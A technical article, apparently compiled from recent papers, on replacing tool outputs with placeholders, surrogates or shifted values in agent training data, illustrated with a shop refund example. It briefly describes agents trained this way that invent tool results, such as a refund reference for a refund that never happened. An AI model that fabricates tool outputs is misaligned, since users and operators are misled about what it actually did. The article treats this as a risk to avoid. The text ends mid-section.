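# Replacing tool outputs with placeholders in agent training data, and its effect on how agents use real outputs

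## Stored agent trajectories and why tool outputs are removed from them

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a shop's order system. The model writes a call, the tool runs and returns text, and the model reads that text before writing its next call or final answer. Developers keep records of these runs and train later models on them, because the record of a finished task shows which tool to call, with what arguments, and what to do with the result.

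The records also hold whatever the tools returned, such as customers' names, rows from a licensed database, or prices that changed the following week. Some developers therefore replace each tool result before training. They use either a typed placeholder, a marker such as `[DATE_1]` that names the kind of value it replaces, or a schema template, which keeps the field names and data types but drops every value. They want to prevent absorption, in which content from tool outputs passes into the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so that the model could later produce that content without the tool.

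It is not yet known whether an agent trained on placeholders still reads real tool outputs, notices when they are wrong and acts on them once it is in use. No published experiment appears to vary how much of each output a placeholder replaces and then measure how the trained agent handles real outputs, so the evidence comes from related work, some of it quite distant.

### Trajectories and supervised fine-tuning

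The stored record of one run is a trajectory. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, write it as a sequence that opens with the task and then alternates between the agent and its tools:

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots)$$

The task is $x$. The agent's turn number $t$, including any reasoning before the tool call, is $a_t$, and the tool output that comes back is $o_t$, which many papers call an observation. A run that finishes with a message to the user ends on the agent's last turn, $a_T$, with no output after it. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) represents the sequence this way for agents that inspect images. It also states that the model generates each $a_t$ from everything before it, while the call and the tool's environment determine $o_t$.

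For example, a user asks a shop's customer-service agent to refund order 4417 if it arrived late. The agent calls `get_order`, which returns the customer's name, a promised date of 2 March, a delivered date of 6 March and an amount of 84.50. The order was four days late, so the agent calls `issue_refund` with the amount returned, receives the reference R-9031 and reports it to the user. In the notation, $x$ is the request, $a_1$ the call to `get_order`, $o_1$ the order details, $a_2$ the call to `issue_refund`, $o_2$ the reference, and $a_3$ the closing message.

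Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce records like this one. The training software joins the trajectory into a single sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the words and word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, summed over the sequence:

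$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the weights slightly, record after record, to lower the total. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a tool-use project, used 30,395 demonstrations for fine-tuning.

In this basic form, the loss treats tokens that a tool returned the same as tokens that the agent wrote. Tool outputs made up about 45% of the 0.71 billion tokens, or roughly 320 million, in the 50,000 terminal sessions that Zhang and colleagues used.

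### How tool content reaches the weights

Tool content has three routes into the weights: direct prediction, copying, and patterns in the agent's decisions.

Direct prediction happens whenever the loss covers the output tokens. If the four digits in the shop's reference R-9031 are arbitrary, nothing in the request or the call determines them, so a model that has never seen this record can do no better than a one-in-ten-thousand guess, which gives a loss of 9.2. The model can lower that loss on this record only by memorising the number. The same holds for the customer's name and, less strictly, for the dates. Training therefore pushes the model hardest to memorise the content most specific to the record, which is usually the content the developer least wants in the model.

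Agents repeat tool outputs in their own text. The amount 84.50 appears in $o_1$ and again in $a_2$, and R-9031 appears in $o_2$ and again in $a_3$. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to use a search engine, includes a run in which the agent must find where the singer behind a certain perfume was born. The search tool returns a passage about Britney Spears, and the agent then writes "McComb, Mississippi" in its reasoning, its next search query and its final answer. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains agents to solve physical problems, adds copies deliberately. Its training data contain rewritten answers that state the observations along with the formulas and substitutions. This makes the derivation clearer, but it also puts more tool content into text that the model must learn to produce.

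A copied value is much easier to predict than the original, as long as the original is still in the context. The model can copy R-9031 from $o_2$ with almost no loss, and it mostly learns to report the reference field. The pressure to memorise the number is weak but not necessarily zero, since a model that remembered it would score just as well as one that copied it.

A model can also learn from tool outputs through patterns in the agent's decisions, even if the agent never repeats a name or number. Suppose the shop has stored ten thousand look-ups, and in nine thousand of them the order was late and a refund followed. The model learns to refund late orders, which is the point of the training. It may also learn that a look-up in this shop usually ends in a refund, a fact about the shop's deliveries that entered the records through the tool outputs. *ACC* (2026), a method for turning trajectories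 into long-context training data, divides the agent's loss into a term for reasoning and tool choice at each turn and a term for the final answer. Every term after the first call depends on outputs the agent had already received. *ACC* points out that even an output token with no loss of its own receives gradients (the adjustments that training computes) indirectly, through the later tokens the agent wrote.

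### Reasons for keeping the content out

Privacy is the most obvious reason to remove tool outputs. The refund record links a named person to a purchase and a delivery date, and other agents handle more sensitive data. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested an agent that manages electronic health records and another that shops online, both of which handle sensitive user data. Its attack used crafted prompts to extract past records from a store of 200 that the agent consults as it works. This isn't direct evidence of leakage from model weights, but training trajectories contain the same kind of records, and deleting a record from a memory store is easier than removing it from weights. In the practitioner's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) says developers should redact user data before a trajectory enters the training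 corpus.

Licensing is a related concern, because a company may have bought the right to query a database but not to distribute its contents. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs the source behind a tool using only the agent's final answers, not the tool outputs. In that setting, the owner can still disconnect the tool. If the model had absorbed the source, the content would remain available after the disconnection and would be included in every copy of the weights. The paper is evidence that answers can reveal a source, but it supports the claim about weights only indirectly.

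Records also go out of date. A week after the run, the customer may have returned order 4417. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, object to storing facts in weights because nobody can reliably inspect, verify or update individual facts there. They excluded factual values retrieved from an external database from the pre-training loss, so the models learned to look those values up and the database could still be edited. *Co-LMLM* (2026), which continues this line of work, adds that recall from weights depends on the model's size and on how often a fact occurred in training. An order that appears in a single record is about as rare as a fact can be. Even if a developer had no privacy concerns, a model trained on stored tool outputs would recall them unreliably, and what it did recall would soon be out of date.

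The design of Zhao and colleagues also reflects a preference that the model learn to consult the shop's order system rather than imitate it. Verma warns that a model trained to predict tool results learns to invent them, producing page contents, field values and confirmation screens where it should have called the tool. In the refund case, the model would produce a plausible reference number for a refund that never took place. The loss falls smoothly throughout training, so the problem does not show on the training dashboard. Verma presents the warning as a working rule, and a controlled comparison would be stronger evidence.

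How strictly tool outputs must be removed depends on the reason for removing them. If the reason is privacy, memorising even one name is a failure, however well the agent uses its tools. Stale facts do harm only when the agent answers from memory even though a tool could have given it better information. A developer who is only concerned about outdated order data can therefore tolerate some memorisation that a hospital cannot.

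### The loss mask

The usual first measure leaves the record intact and changes only which tokens count. A loss mask gives each token a number $m_j$, equal to 1 if the agent wrote the token and 0 if it came from a tool, the user or the system instructions. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{m}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{j} m_j \log p_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j})}{\sum_{j} m_j}$$

The condition $y_{<j}$ is unchanged, so the model still reads every earlier tool output when it predicts the agent's next token, but it is no longer trained to predict the outputs. *Davinci-Tool* and *TriPhysBench* train this way, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as the standard practice, though they argue for putting the output tokens back into the loss.

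The mask is simple to define but easy to get wrong. Verma advises developers to label each stretch of text by its origin while they assemble the trajectory, and to check before training that the mask has the right length and that some tokens count toward the loss. He gives the example of the Qwen3.5 models, whose chat template lacks the markers that a common training library uses to find the agent's tokens. The library then either stops with an error or returns a mask of zeros. If it returns zeros, training appears to run normally but the model learns nothing.

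Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, apply a mask where the tool outputs are literally database rows. Their agent, built at JPMorganChase, turns questions into queries in the database language SQL. It has three read-only tools: one searches the stored cell values, one runs a query and returns the rows, and one profiles a column with its range and sample entries. The mask belongs to the reinforcement-learning stage, in which the model makes its own attempts and training raises the probability of those that score well. It takes the form

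$$m_j = m_j^{\text{comp}} \cdot m_j^{\text{tool}}$$

where $m_j^{\text{comp}}$ removes padding and truncated text, and $m_j^{\text{tool}}$ is 0 over every tool output and 1 over the agent's tokens. Kakkar and colleagues give two grounds for it. Without the mask, training would reward the model for memorising the contents of particular databases, and it would also distort the learning signal with tokens that the model never chose.

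Their accuracy figures do not show whether the mask prevents memorisation, because the 69 training databases do not overlap with the evaluation databases, and a model that had memorised every training row would gain nothing on the test. The agent is also designed to copy stored values. It uses the value search to find the exact stored spelling of a name or category, then puts that spelling into the query's filter condition. The query consists of the agent's own tokens, so the mask is 1 for the copied value too.

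Jin and colleagues compared training with and without a mask on the retrieved text. They trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on two question-answering datasets, with a search tool over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and scored them on seven datasets by exact match with the reference answer. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it, and did better with the mask on all seven datasets. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.303 with the mask and 0.262 without it. The unmasked average was below the 0.270 of a model of the same size that was given retrieved passages without this training. On two of the harder multi-step datasets, Musique and Bamboogle, the smaller model did slightly better without the mask, scoring 0.053 against 0.049 and 0.104 against 0.088.

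This is good evidence that masking helps an agent learn to search under reinforcement learning, but weak evidence about absorption, because the test measures correct answers and not what the model can recite without the tool. The gain most likely comes from removing a distortion in the learning signal. Without the mask, the algorithm raises the probability of retrieved passages that happened to appear in successful attempts and lowers it for passages in failed ones, although the model wrote neither. Supervised fine-tuning on stored records has no such scoring step, so the gain may not be the same size there. The comparison also does not supply the missing experiment on placeholders, since both versions of the model read the full retrieved text throughout.

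### What masking leaves in the refund record

Applied to order 4417, the mask gives the following.

| Part of the record | Content | Mask | Tool values the model still learns to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Request for a refund if order 4417 was late | 0 | |
| $a_1$ | Call to `get_order` for 4417 | 1 | none |
| $o_1$ | Customer name, 2 March, 6 March, 84.50 | 0 | |
| $a_2$ | Call to `issue_refund` with 84.50 | 1 | 84.50 |
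| $o_2$ | R-9031 | 0 | |
| $a_3$ | Message to the user with the reference | 1 | R-9031 |

The model is no longer trained to predict the tool outputs directly. The customer's name is no longer a target, unless the agent used it to greet the customer. But 84.50 and R-9031 are still targets because the agent wrote them, and so is the decision to refund. If the agent had reasoned aloud before its second call, as most current agents do, the two dates would probably be targets as well.

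A developer could extend the loss mask to the copied values, much as Zhao and colleagues exclude retrieved facts from the loss. But training would then no longer teach the agent to put the correct amount into `issue_refund`, which is a large part of what it could learn from this record. The output would also remain in the context, where it would influence every later token included in the loss.

Replacing the output goes further. Suppose $o_1$ now contains only `[NAME_1]`, `[DATE_1]`, `[DATE_2]` and `[AMOUNT_1]`. The model can no longer read the real values there or be trained to predict them, so it cannot learn finer patterns that depended on them, such as a habit of passing refunds above a certain sum to a manager. It can still learn cruder patterns, because the calls to `issue_refund` remain in the records and are just as frequent. Copying ends only if the developer also edits the agent's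 turns. Otherwise, R-9031 in the closing message becomes an unsupported target, meaning a token that nothing in the remaining context determines.

The mask had a considerable advantage over replacement because it let the model train on the same kind of text it would read in use. A record with placeholders shows an agent that looks up an order, receives two date markers and issues a refund, with nothing to indicate that the second date fell after the first. In use, `get_order` returns real dates, which creates a train-deploy mismatch. *search r1 does the model actually learn to search* (2026) reports that one model, retrained with a search tool that returned nothing, went from about 1.1 searches per question to about 3.2, which suggests that empty results can shift an agent's habits during training. From enough records like the refund example, an agent could learn to refund every order it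 looks up, and nobody would notice the problem on order 4417 because that order really was late.

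## Choosing how much of each tool output to replace

Instead of hiding every value in the `get_order` result, the developer could hide fewer values or hide the same ones in a different way. Removing the customer's name does little harm to the training because the name plays no part in the refund decision. The dates, however, determine that decision, and the amount has to reach the refund call unchanged. A developer therefore does best to choose how much of a tool output to replace (the granularity) field by field, and to decide separately what to put in place of each value.

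### Seven forms of one tool output

Suppose the customer on order 4417 is Anna Lindqvist. The table shows the `get_order` result in seven forms, from the one closest to a real output down to no output at all. The first row uses surrogate values, which are invented values of the same type and format as the real ones.

The middle columns cover what the later steps need: which field to read, whether the order was late, and how much to refund. The last column lists the real content that can still pass into the weights, assuming a loss mask covers the tool outputs and the agent's later turns contain no value the developer has hidden. "Refund frequency" is the share of look-ups that end in a refund.

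| Form | `get_order` result in the training record | Field to read | Late? | Amount to refund | Real content open to absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate values | `customer: Ines Moreau, promised: 11 May, delivered: 15 May, amount: 61.20` | Yes | Yes, if the invented dates keep their order | Yes, as 61.20 | Refund frequency; length of the delay, if the dates keep their gap |
| Typed placeholders, sensitive values only | `customer: [NAME_1], promised: 2 March, delivered: 6 March, amount: 84.50` | Yes | Yes | Yes, as 84.50 | The amount, and any date the agent repeats, by copying; how refunds vary with dates and amounts |
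| Typed placeholders, all values, numbered | `customer: [NAME_1], promised: [DATE_1], delivered: [DATE_2], amount: [AMOUNT_1]` | Yes | No | Only as `[AMOUNT_1]` | Refund frequency |
| Schema template | `customer: string, promised: date, delivered: date, amount: number` | Yes | No | No | Refund frequency |
| Status line | `one record returned` | No | No | No | Refund frequency; how often a look-up finds an order |
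| One fixed marker | `[TOOL OUTPUT]` | No | No | No | Refund frequency |
| Turn deleted | (nothing) | No | No | No | Refund frequency |

Leaving out the loss mask matters only for the record that hides just the sensitive values, because the model would then be trained to predict its real dates and amount. The other records contain no real values to predict. A model might memorise the name Ines Moreau from them, but she is not a real person.

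The assumption about later turns matters more. If the output contains only `[AMOUNT_1]`, or even less detail, and the refund call still contains 84.50, the agent is trained to produce an amount it can't get from the output, which increases the pressure to memorise it. If the output instead contains a surrogate value of 61.20, training on the record teaches the agent to refund a different amount from the one it read.

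Numbered placeholders show whether two values are the same. If the look-up had returned two orders from the same customer, `[NAME_1]` would appear twice and the model could tell that one person placed both, whereas a bare `[NAME]` makes any two customers look alike. The numbers do not preserve the size or order of the original values. A developer could number the dates chronologically, but the model would then learn to compare the numbers in the placeholders, which would not help it compare real dates such as "2 March" and "6 March".

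A schema template also loses the identity of the records, and it loses their number if the developer writes the same template whatever the tool returned. A status line shows whether the call succeeded and how many records it returned, but drops the fields. A fixed marker looks the same whether the tool returned an order, an empty list or a time-out, so an agent that sensibly repeated a call after a time-out appears to have repeated it for no reason. Deleting the output turn leaves one call directly after another. A trajectory with all its outputs deleted would fail the cleaning rules for agent records in *TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which require at least one call with a matching response.

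Refund frequency remains visible in all seven forms, so a shop can't keep its refund policy secret by editing tool outputs. The agent's actions can reveal other information too. *RedAct* (2026), a method for disclosing agent traces without revealing the skill behind them, lists formulas, thresholds, tool choices, workflow dependencies and validation routines among the content worth protecting.

### Surrogates or typed placeholders

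In practice, a developer who wants to remove every real value usually chooses between surrogates and numbered placeholders. Peng and colleagues, at Tencent and two universities, chose surrogates for a large collection of trajectories from real software-development and workplace tasks. Their pipeline looked for names, email addresses, card numbers, passwords, file paths and internal domains, and replaced them with random synthetic values of the same type. Within a trajectory, it replaced every occurrence of a value with the same surrogate, including in the agent's reasoning and tool-call arguments. If an agent read a path in one output and opened it in the next call, the same invented path therefore appeared in both places.

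They then rearranged the trajectories into long-context exercises and computed the training loss on every token, including those in tool outputs. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on any one of three kinds of exercise beat the same model without this stage on all 12 agent benchmarks. A model can evidently train on surrogates and still use tools well. The result does not show that surrogates work better than placeholders, because the team did not compare replacement forms and every model was fine-tuned further on public agent data before the tests.

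When the loss covers every token, protection depends on the program that detects sensitive values, because the choice of replacement does nothing for a value the program misses. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) ran one detector with three kinds of replacement, and about a quarter of the known personal values survived with each. Surrogates give a surviving name some cover from human readers, who cannot tell it from the invented names around it but would notice it among `[NAME]` markers. A model can memorise the name during training in either case.

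Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, measured a different risk, that a model can identify the hidden text. They gave a language model one hidden mention of a person and ten candidate names, so chance accuracy was 10%. On European court judgments, the model chose correctly 99.5% of the time with the original text, 34% with the placeholder `[PERSON]` and 11% with surrogates. They suggest that the model had already read the published judgments and could recall the name when it saw a placeholder, but that a conflicting name suppressed the recall. On German hospital letters with restricted access, accuracy stayed close to chance with both placeholders and surrogates. A shop's orders are more like the hospital letters, so this advantage of surrogates probably matters little there, but it could matter for a licensed database of facts that are also public.

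Surrogates are hard to keep consistent. Maier and colleagues generated each surrogate from the text of the name, after removing titles and punctuation, so "Dr. Weber" matched "weber" but "Weber" did not match "Kay Weber". On a collection of company emails, the surrogates for people changed between documents at a rate of 37.7%. The same mistake can happen in an agent's record. If the user signs a message "Anna" and the order system returns "Anna Lindqvist", a program that matches on spelling will treat one customer as two. With placeholders, the same error would label her `[NAME_1]` and `[NAME_2]`, which would be easier to spot in a review.

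Format-preserving encryption solves part of this. It uses a secret key to turn a 16-digit card number into another 16-digit number and a date into another valid date, as described in *Prεεmpt* (2025), a system for cleaning prompts. The same input and key always give the same output, so exact repeats stay consistent. However, reusing one key across all trajectories makes the replacement a permanent alias for the person. Encryption also doesn't keep values in order, so it can easily turn 6 March into a date before the encrypted version of 2 March.

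### Keeping the relation while hiding the values

Independently invented dates can do more damage than placeholders. If the developer picks the promised and actual delivery dates at random, the order arrives early about half the time, yet the agent still refunds it. Placeholders keep the model from learning that lateness matters, but training on a mixture of late and early orders that all end in refunds teaches it that lateness does not matter, much as shuffled outputs might.

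The way round this is to work out what the next action depends on and keep that. Write $g(o)$ for the feature of the output $o$ that decides the action. In the refund case, $g(o)$ is true if the delivered date is later than the promised date. A replacement $\tilde{o}$ leaves the decision intact if

$$g(\tilde{o}) = g(o)$$

whatever else it changes. A shared date shift meets this condition cheaply. The developer picks a random number of days $k$ for the trajectory and adds it to every date $d$:

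$$d'_i = d_i + k \quad\Rightarrow\quad d'_j - d'_i = d_j - d_i$$

With $k = 70$, the promised date moves from 2 March to 11 May and the delivery date from 6 March to 15 May, so the order is still four days late. Because 70 is a multiple of seven, both dates also keep their weekdays, which matters if the shop counts delays in working days.

The developer has to shift every date in the trajectory, including those in the user's message and today's date in the system instructions. If the shop accepts claims for 30 days after delivery and the developer shifts only the dates in the tool output, the delivery date may fall after today's date. Even a consistent shift causes errors with seasonal rules, since a December purchase moved to April can lose its extended returns period.

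Date shifting also preserves the intervals between dates. A single gap of four days identifies nobody, but someone who knows roughly when a patient made twenty hospital visits could match the sequence of nineteen gaps. Maier and colleagues say that anyone who releases text that keeps its dates needs to shift them, because dates can re-identify people. They left the dates unchanged in their own experiments, so they didn't measure how much protection shifting gives or what its drawbacks are.

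Amounts need a different transformation. Multiplying every amount in the trajectory by the same positive factor preserves their order and keeps totals correct. Adding a constant preserves order but breaks totals. For example, items at 40.00 and 44.50 sum to 84.50, but after adding 5 to all three figures, the items sum to 94.50 and the stated total is 89.50. Either method can move an amount across a fixed threshold. If refunds above 100 must go to a manager, a factor of 1.3 turns an 84.50 refund that the agent issued itself into one of 109.85, and the record now shows the agent breaking the rule. A developer who knows about the threshold can restrict the factor so that every amount stays on the same side of it.

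A developer can also drop both dates and write the relation itself into the output:

`customer: [NAME_1], delivered_after_promised: true, amount: 84.50`

This hides the dates and even the length of the delay, and the refund still makes sense. But the real `get_order` has no such field, so the agent trains on reading a ready-made answer and then, in use, has to compare two dates, which it never practised. A shop that can add the field to the real tool avoids the mismatch and probably gets a more reliable agent, since ordinary code then does the comparison. If the shop can't change the tool, shifted dates are the better choice.

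Another option is generalisation, which replaces details with vaguer but true descriptions. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) uses a language model to choose among such descriptions at several levels of abstraction. The advantage is that nothing in the result is false, but the right level depends on the decision the agent has to make. If "between 50 and 100" replaces an amount of 84.50, the agent can still apply the manager rule but no longer knows how much to refund. If "early March" replaces both dates, the agent can no longer tell that one was late.

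### Evidence from anonymised text

Most comparisons of deletion, labels and surrogates come from text anonymisation, where nobody calls a tool. Two recent ones appear to contradict each other.

In *Anonymous-by-Construction*, Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026) used a standard collection of more than 10,000 customer-service conversations. They used an off-the-shelf sentiment scorer to rate how positive or negative each original conversation was, from −1 to 1. They then fine-tuned BERT, a small model that reads text but does not generate it, to predict that rating from the anonymised version alone. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings.

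Deleting the sensitive words gave an error of 0.417. Replacing them with similar words, using the same detection method, gave an error of 0.055. A separate pipeline, in which the language model GPT-oss found and rewrote the values itself, had an error of 0.029.

The comparison between 0.417 and 0.055 is fairly well controlled, because the detection method is the same. But that method selects any word that is improbable in its context according to a language model, so it removes far more than names and order numbers, and Albanese and colleagues attribute the poor result to the number of words removed. The further improvement to 0.029 involved both better substitutes and a different detection method, so their effects can't be separated. Typed placeholders were not a separate condition. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used anonymisation tool, had an error of 0.030, practically as good as GPT-oss,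 but it missed 44% of the annotated personal data, and text that has hardly changed is easy to learn from.

Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026), in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, found that type labels worked better than synthetic values. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches stored documents and a language model answers from them. They anonymised 800 news articles, emails and court judgments, had GPT-4o-mini summarise each one, and compared each summary with the model's summary of the original. They measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 1 how much of the wording two texts share in the same order.

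| Replacement in the stored documents | News | Emails | Court judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Type labels | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Synthetic values | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

One difference between the studies is when they used the anonymised text. Albanese and colleagues trained a model on it, while Bodea and colleagues gave it as input to a model that was already trained. This can't be the whole explanation, because *SurrogateShield* (2026), a privacy filter for users' queries, also worked with an already trained model and found the opposite. By an automatic measure of similarity over 1,123 queries, surrogates retained 94.85% of the meaning and placeholders 81.59%.

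The tasks explain more of the results. A false name has almost no effect on whether a conversation sounds angry, so substitution was nearly harmless in the sentiment task. In the summary task, a model that accurately reported an invented name scored lower because its summary overlapped less with the original, while a model that read `<PERSON>` could leave the name out. The surrogates may also have been poor, because Bodea and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to fill in unnumbered labels, and it had no reliable way to tell when two `<PERSON>` labels meant the same person. Deletion did well in their study because they removed only the names, dates and similar items that Presidio had found, and left the rest of each sentence alone.

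Neither study settles how much to replace in agent training data. In both, the task could be done fairly well without the hidden values, while a refund agent has to compare the dates and pass on the amount. Albanese and colleagues also tested BERT on anonymised conversations, the same kind of text it was trained on, so the errors they measured don't include any caused by a mismatch between training and deployment.

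Sadani and Kumar measured the effect of a mismatch between training and test text. They trained a small model from scratch on 400 English documents, such as invoices and payslips, to mark personal information, and tested it on 100 documents with the original values. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (how many of the marked items are right) with recall (how many of the real items the model finds). Training on original text gave 0.960, and training on surrogates from a rule-based generator gave 0.656. Training on bracketed labels gave 0.000, because the model had learned to find the labels and the test documents had none.

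With surrogates, the model was almost always right about what it marked (precision 0.984) but missed about half the real values (recall 0.493). In a smaller comparison with 160 training documents, rule-based surrogates scored 0.506, while more natural-looking ones, with names, addresses and dates supplied by a small language model, scored 0.346. Sadani and Kumar attribute the lower score to the language model repeatedly drawing on a narrow pool of examples. This suggests that surrogates for tool outputs should cover the full range of real values, including amounts in the thousands, missing fields and foreign date formats, because training only on tidy orders under 100 would create another mismatch with real outputs.

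The name-tagging model's score of zero with labels overstates the danger for an agent. Its task was to find exactly the items that the labels had replaced, and it had no knowledge of names before training. A language model has read many real dates before it is fine-tuned on trajectories, so it is unlikely to forget what a date is. It might still stop comparing two dates before refunding an order, but the name-tagging result isn't evidence for or against that.

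The better replacement depends on the task, even when the same spans are hidden in the same documents. Maier and colleagues ran already trained models over the German hospital letters. In classifying the sections of a letter, a model scored 0.749 on the original text and lost 0.072 with surrogates but only 0.038 with placeholders. For tagging names, its agreement with its own output on the original text was 0.611 with surrogates and 0.004 with placeholders. Choosing the next tool is a little like classifying a section, because the general meaning of the text is often enough. Filling in the amount for `issue_refund` is more like tagging, because it requires one exact value. Training on placeholders might therefore teach agents to choose tools adequately but fill in arguments badly. This is an analogy, and nobody appears to have tested it on trained agents.

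The closest evidence from agents comes from *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026), which involved no training. Xia and Park replaced private paths and passwords in transcripts of agents working in software repositories, then asked four already-trained models to continue the work. A local program kept the real values for use when a tool ran. On 200 tasks, the models succeeded 93.5% to 100% of the time with the raw transcripts. With generic labels, all four succeeded 2.5% of the time. Success rates were 20.5% to 38.5% with typed placeholders, made of a category name and a code, and 89.5% to 100% with the replacements that Xia and Park designed.

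Their design keeps whatever a later command is likely to need. The path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, which hides the user, the company and the document's subject but still shows that the file is a PDF in the legal folder. The successful version therefore also contains typed placeholders. In a trial of 12 tasks with a much smaller model, removing the visible path endings cut the share of answers ready to execute from 66.7% to zero. Passwords become random strings in the same format, because a generic label such as `API_KEY` can lead a model to treat the password as missing.

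Twelve tasks are very few, and the 200 are synthetic. Some of the gap is also built into the test, since a model that has seen only `PATH` has no way to know the right file's name. Still, a second set of 160 items from an existing agent benchmark gave the same ranking, with typed placeholders between 26.9% and 36.9% and the structure-preserving version between 87.5% and 95%. The useful lesson for training data is to keep the parts of a value that the next call uses, whether or not the rest looks real. How far the percentages carry over to training is unknown, because these models were given placeholders without any preparation and never had to go back to real outputs.

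### A procedure by field

*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single strategy suits every text, and defines each job by two goals, what to protect and what to preserve. For a trajectory, the second goal is that each of the agent's actions should still follow from what precedes it.

Some records should be removed entirely before a developer decides which fields to replace. Peng and colleagues discarded whole trajectories that involved internal documents or prominent company names, and used a language model to find tasks whose subject was sensitive even without any names. For the remaining records, a developer can make most decisions once per tool, because every `get_order` result, for example, has the same fields. *ToolMinimize* (2026) similarly uses a tool's schema to decide how to treat each field in the arguments an agent sends. It sorts personal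 data into ten categories with sensitivity levels from 1 to 4, placing direct identifiers, health and financial data at the top and habits and schedules lower down. The same categories would work for tool outputs, though *ToolMinimize* does not test this.

The developer then checks how later turns use each field. If no later turn uses a field, the developer can replace it with anything in the right format. For the other fields, the replacement depends on the kind of content.

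| Field | Suggested replacement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers (names, order numbers, paths, passwords) | Surrogates in the same format, consistent across the trajectory; keep the parts that later calls use | Indirect evidence: Xia and Park for finished models, Sadani and Kumar for training a name tagger |
| Free text | Swap each sensitive fact for another of the same type, or generalise it; then check the later turns | Evidence that a language model can do the rewriting; reasoning about the effect on training |
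| Numbers that the agent compares | One shift for all dates, one factor for all amounts, with a check on thresholds | Reasoning; Maier and colleagues recommend date shifting without testing it |
| Error messages | Keep the wording; put surrogates in place of identifiers inside it | Reasoning |
| Status codes | Keep | Reasoning |

Free text takes the most work to replace. The order might have a delivery note such as "Left with neighbour, customer in hospital." *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) had a language model rewrite tool-call records of this kind, with instructions to replace each sensitive fact with a truly different one about the same person, such as another diagnosis, and to leave tool names, field names, identifiers and dates unchanged. The method rejected a rewrite if the number of actions or observations changed, or if the text was too similar to the original or too different from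 it. Of the 493 records, 428 passed these checks.

Those checks catch structural errors but miss replacements that remove the reason for a later action. If the agent extended a customer's return period because she was in hospital, and the rewrite says she was at a wedding, the extension no longer makes sense. The developer also needs a person or another model to check that the later turns still follow from the rewritten output. A more general replacement, such as "customer away for medical reasons", would have passed this second check.

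An error message is often the only explanation for what the agent did next. After "No order 4471 for this customer", an agent might notice that it swapped two digits and try again. If a placeholder replaced the message, the second call would be unexplained. Peng and colleagues counted recovery from errors among the patterns worth keeping and rejected a trajectory only when more than 70% of its tool responses were errors. The wording of an error message is rarely sensitive, but it may contain strings that are. Xia and Park describe a process listing with a live password in the middle of a shell command, where a scanner looking for plain assignments would have missed it.

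Status codes reveal little, because thousands of orders share the code `delivered`, and the agent's next action often depends only on the code. The exceptions are codes that are themselves sensitive, such as a positive test result or a frozen account. Even those are fairly safe for privacy if the developer has already changed the name and every other identifier. Licensing is stricter, because credit agencies sell codes such as credit ratings. A developer who trains on an agency's outputs has to replace each rating with another valid one, and an agent that approved a loan on the original rating may have to refuse it on the new one.

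## Repairing later turns that relied on the removed content

Replacing a tool output does not change the agent's own turns. Suppose a developer puts numbered placeholders in both tool outputs for order 4417, including `[REF_1]` for the refund reference. The agent's next turn is still "Four days late, so refund 84.50", followed by a call to `issue_refund` for 84.50. Its closing message still gives the customer the delay, the amount and the reference R-9031. Training on this record rewards the model for stating facts that the tool outputs no longer contain.

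These facts are unsupported targets. To estimate how much a target depended on the removed output, a developer can compute its probability twice. Write $c_j^{+}$ for everything before token $y_j$ with the original outputs in place, $c_j^{-}$ for the same text with the placeholders, and $q$ for the model before training. The gap is

$$\Delta_j = \log q(y_j \mid c_j^{+}) - \log q(y_j \mid c_j^{-})$$

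*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) used this gap to find text that depended on written guidance removed from its training records. In the refund record, the model can copy 84.50 from the original output with almost no loss. If the placeholders leave it guessing among 5,000 equally likely prices, the loss is 8.5, so the gap is also about 8.5.

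Training can lower that loss by making the model memorise the amount, which the developer was trying to prevent. It can also teach the model to invent a plausible delay and price after any look-up, and the model may keep doing this in deployment, even when the true figures are in its context. Training on a record whose later turns haven't been repaired can therefore be worse than training on the original.

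### Copied values, computed values and decisions

Copied values are the easiest dependence to find. The 84.50 in the refund call matches the output exactly. Agents also reformat what they copy, so a database date of `2026-03-06` may become "6 March" or "last Friday" in a message to the customer.

Computed values don't appear in the tool output. `get_order` returned two dates but not the delay between them, so a search for its values will never find "four days". It will also miss totals, counts such as "you have three open orders", and the word "late".

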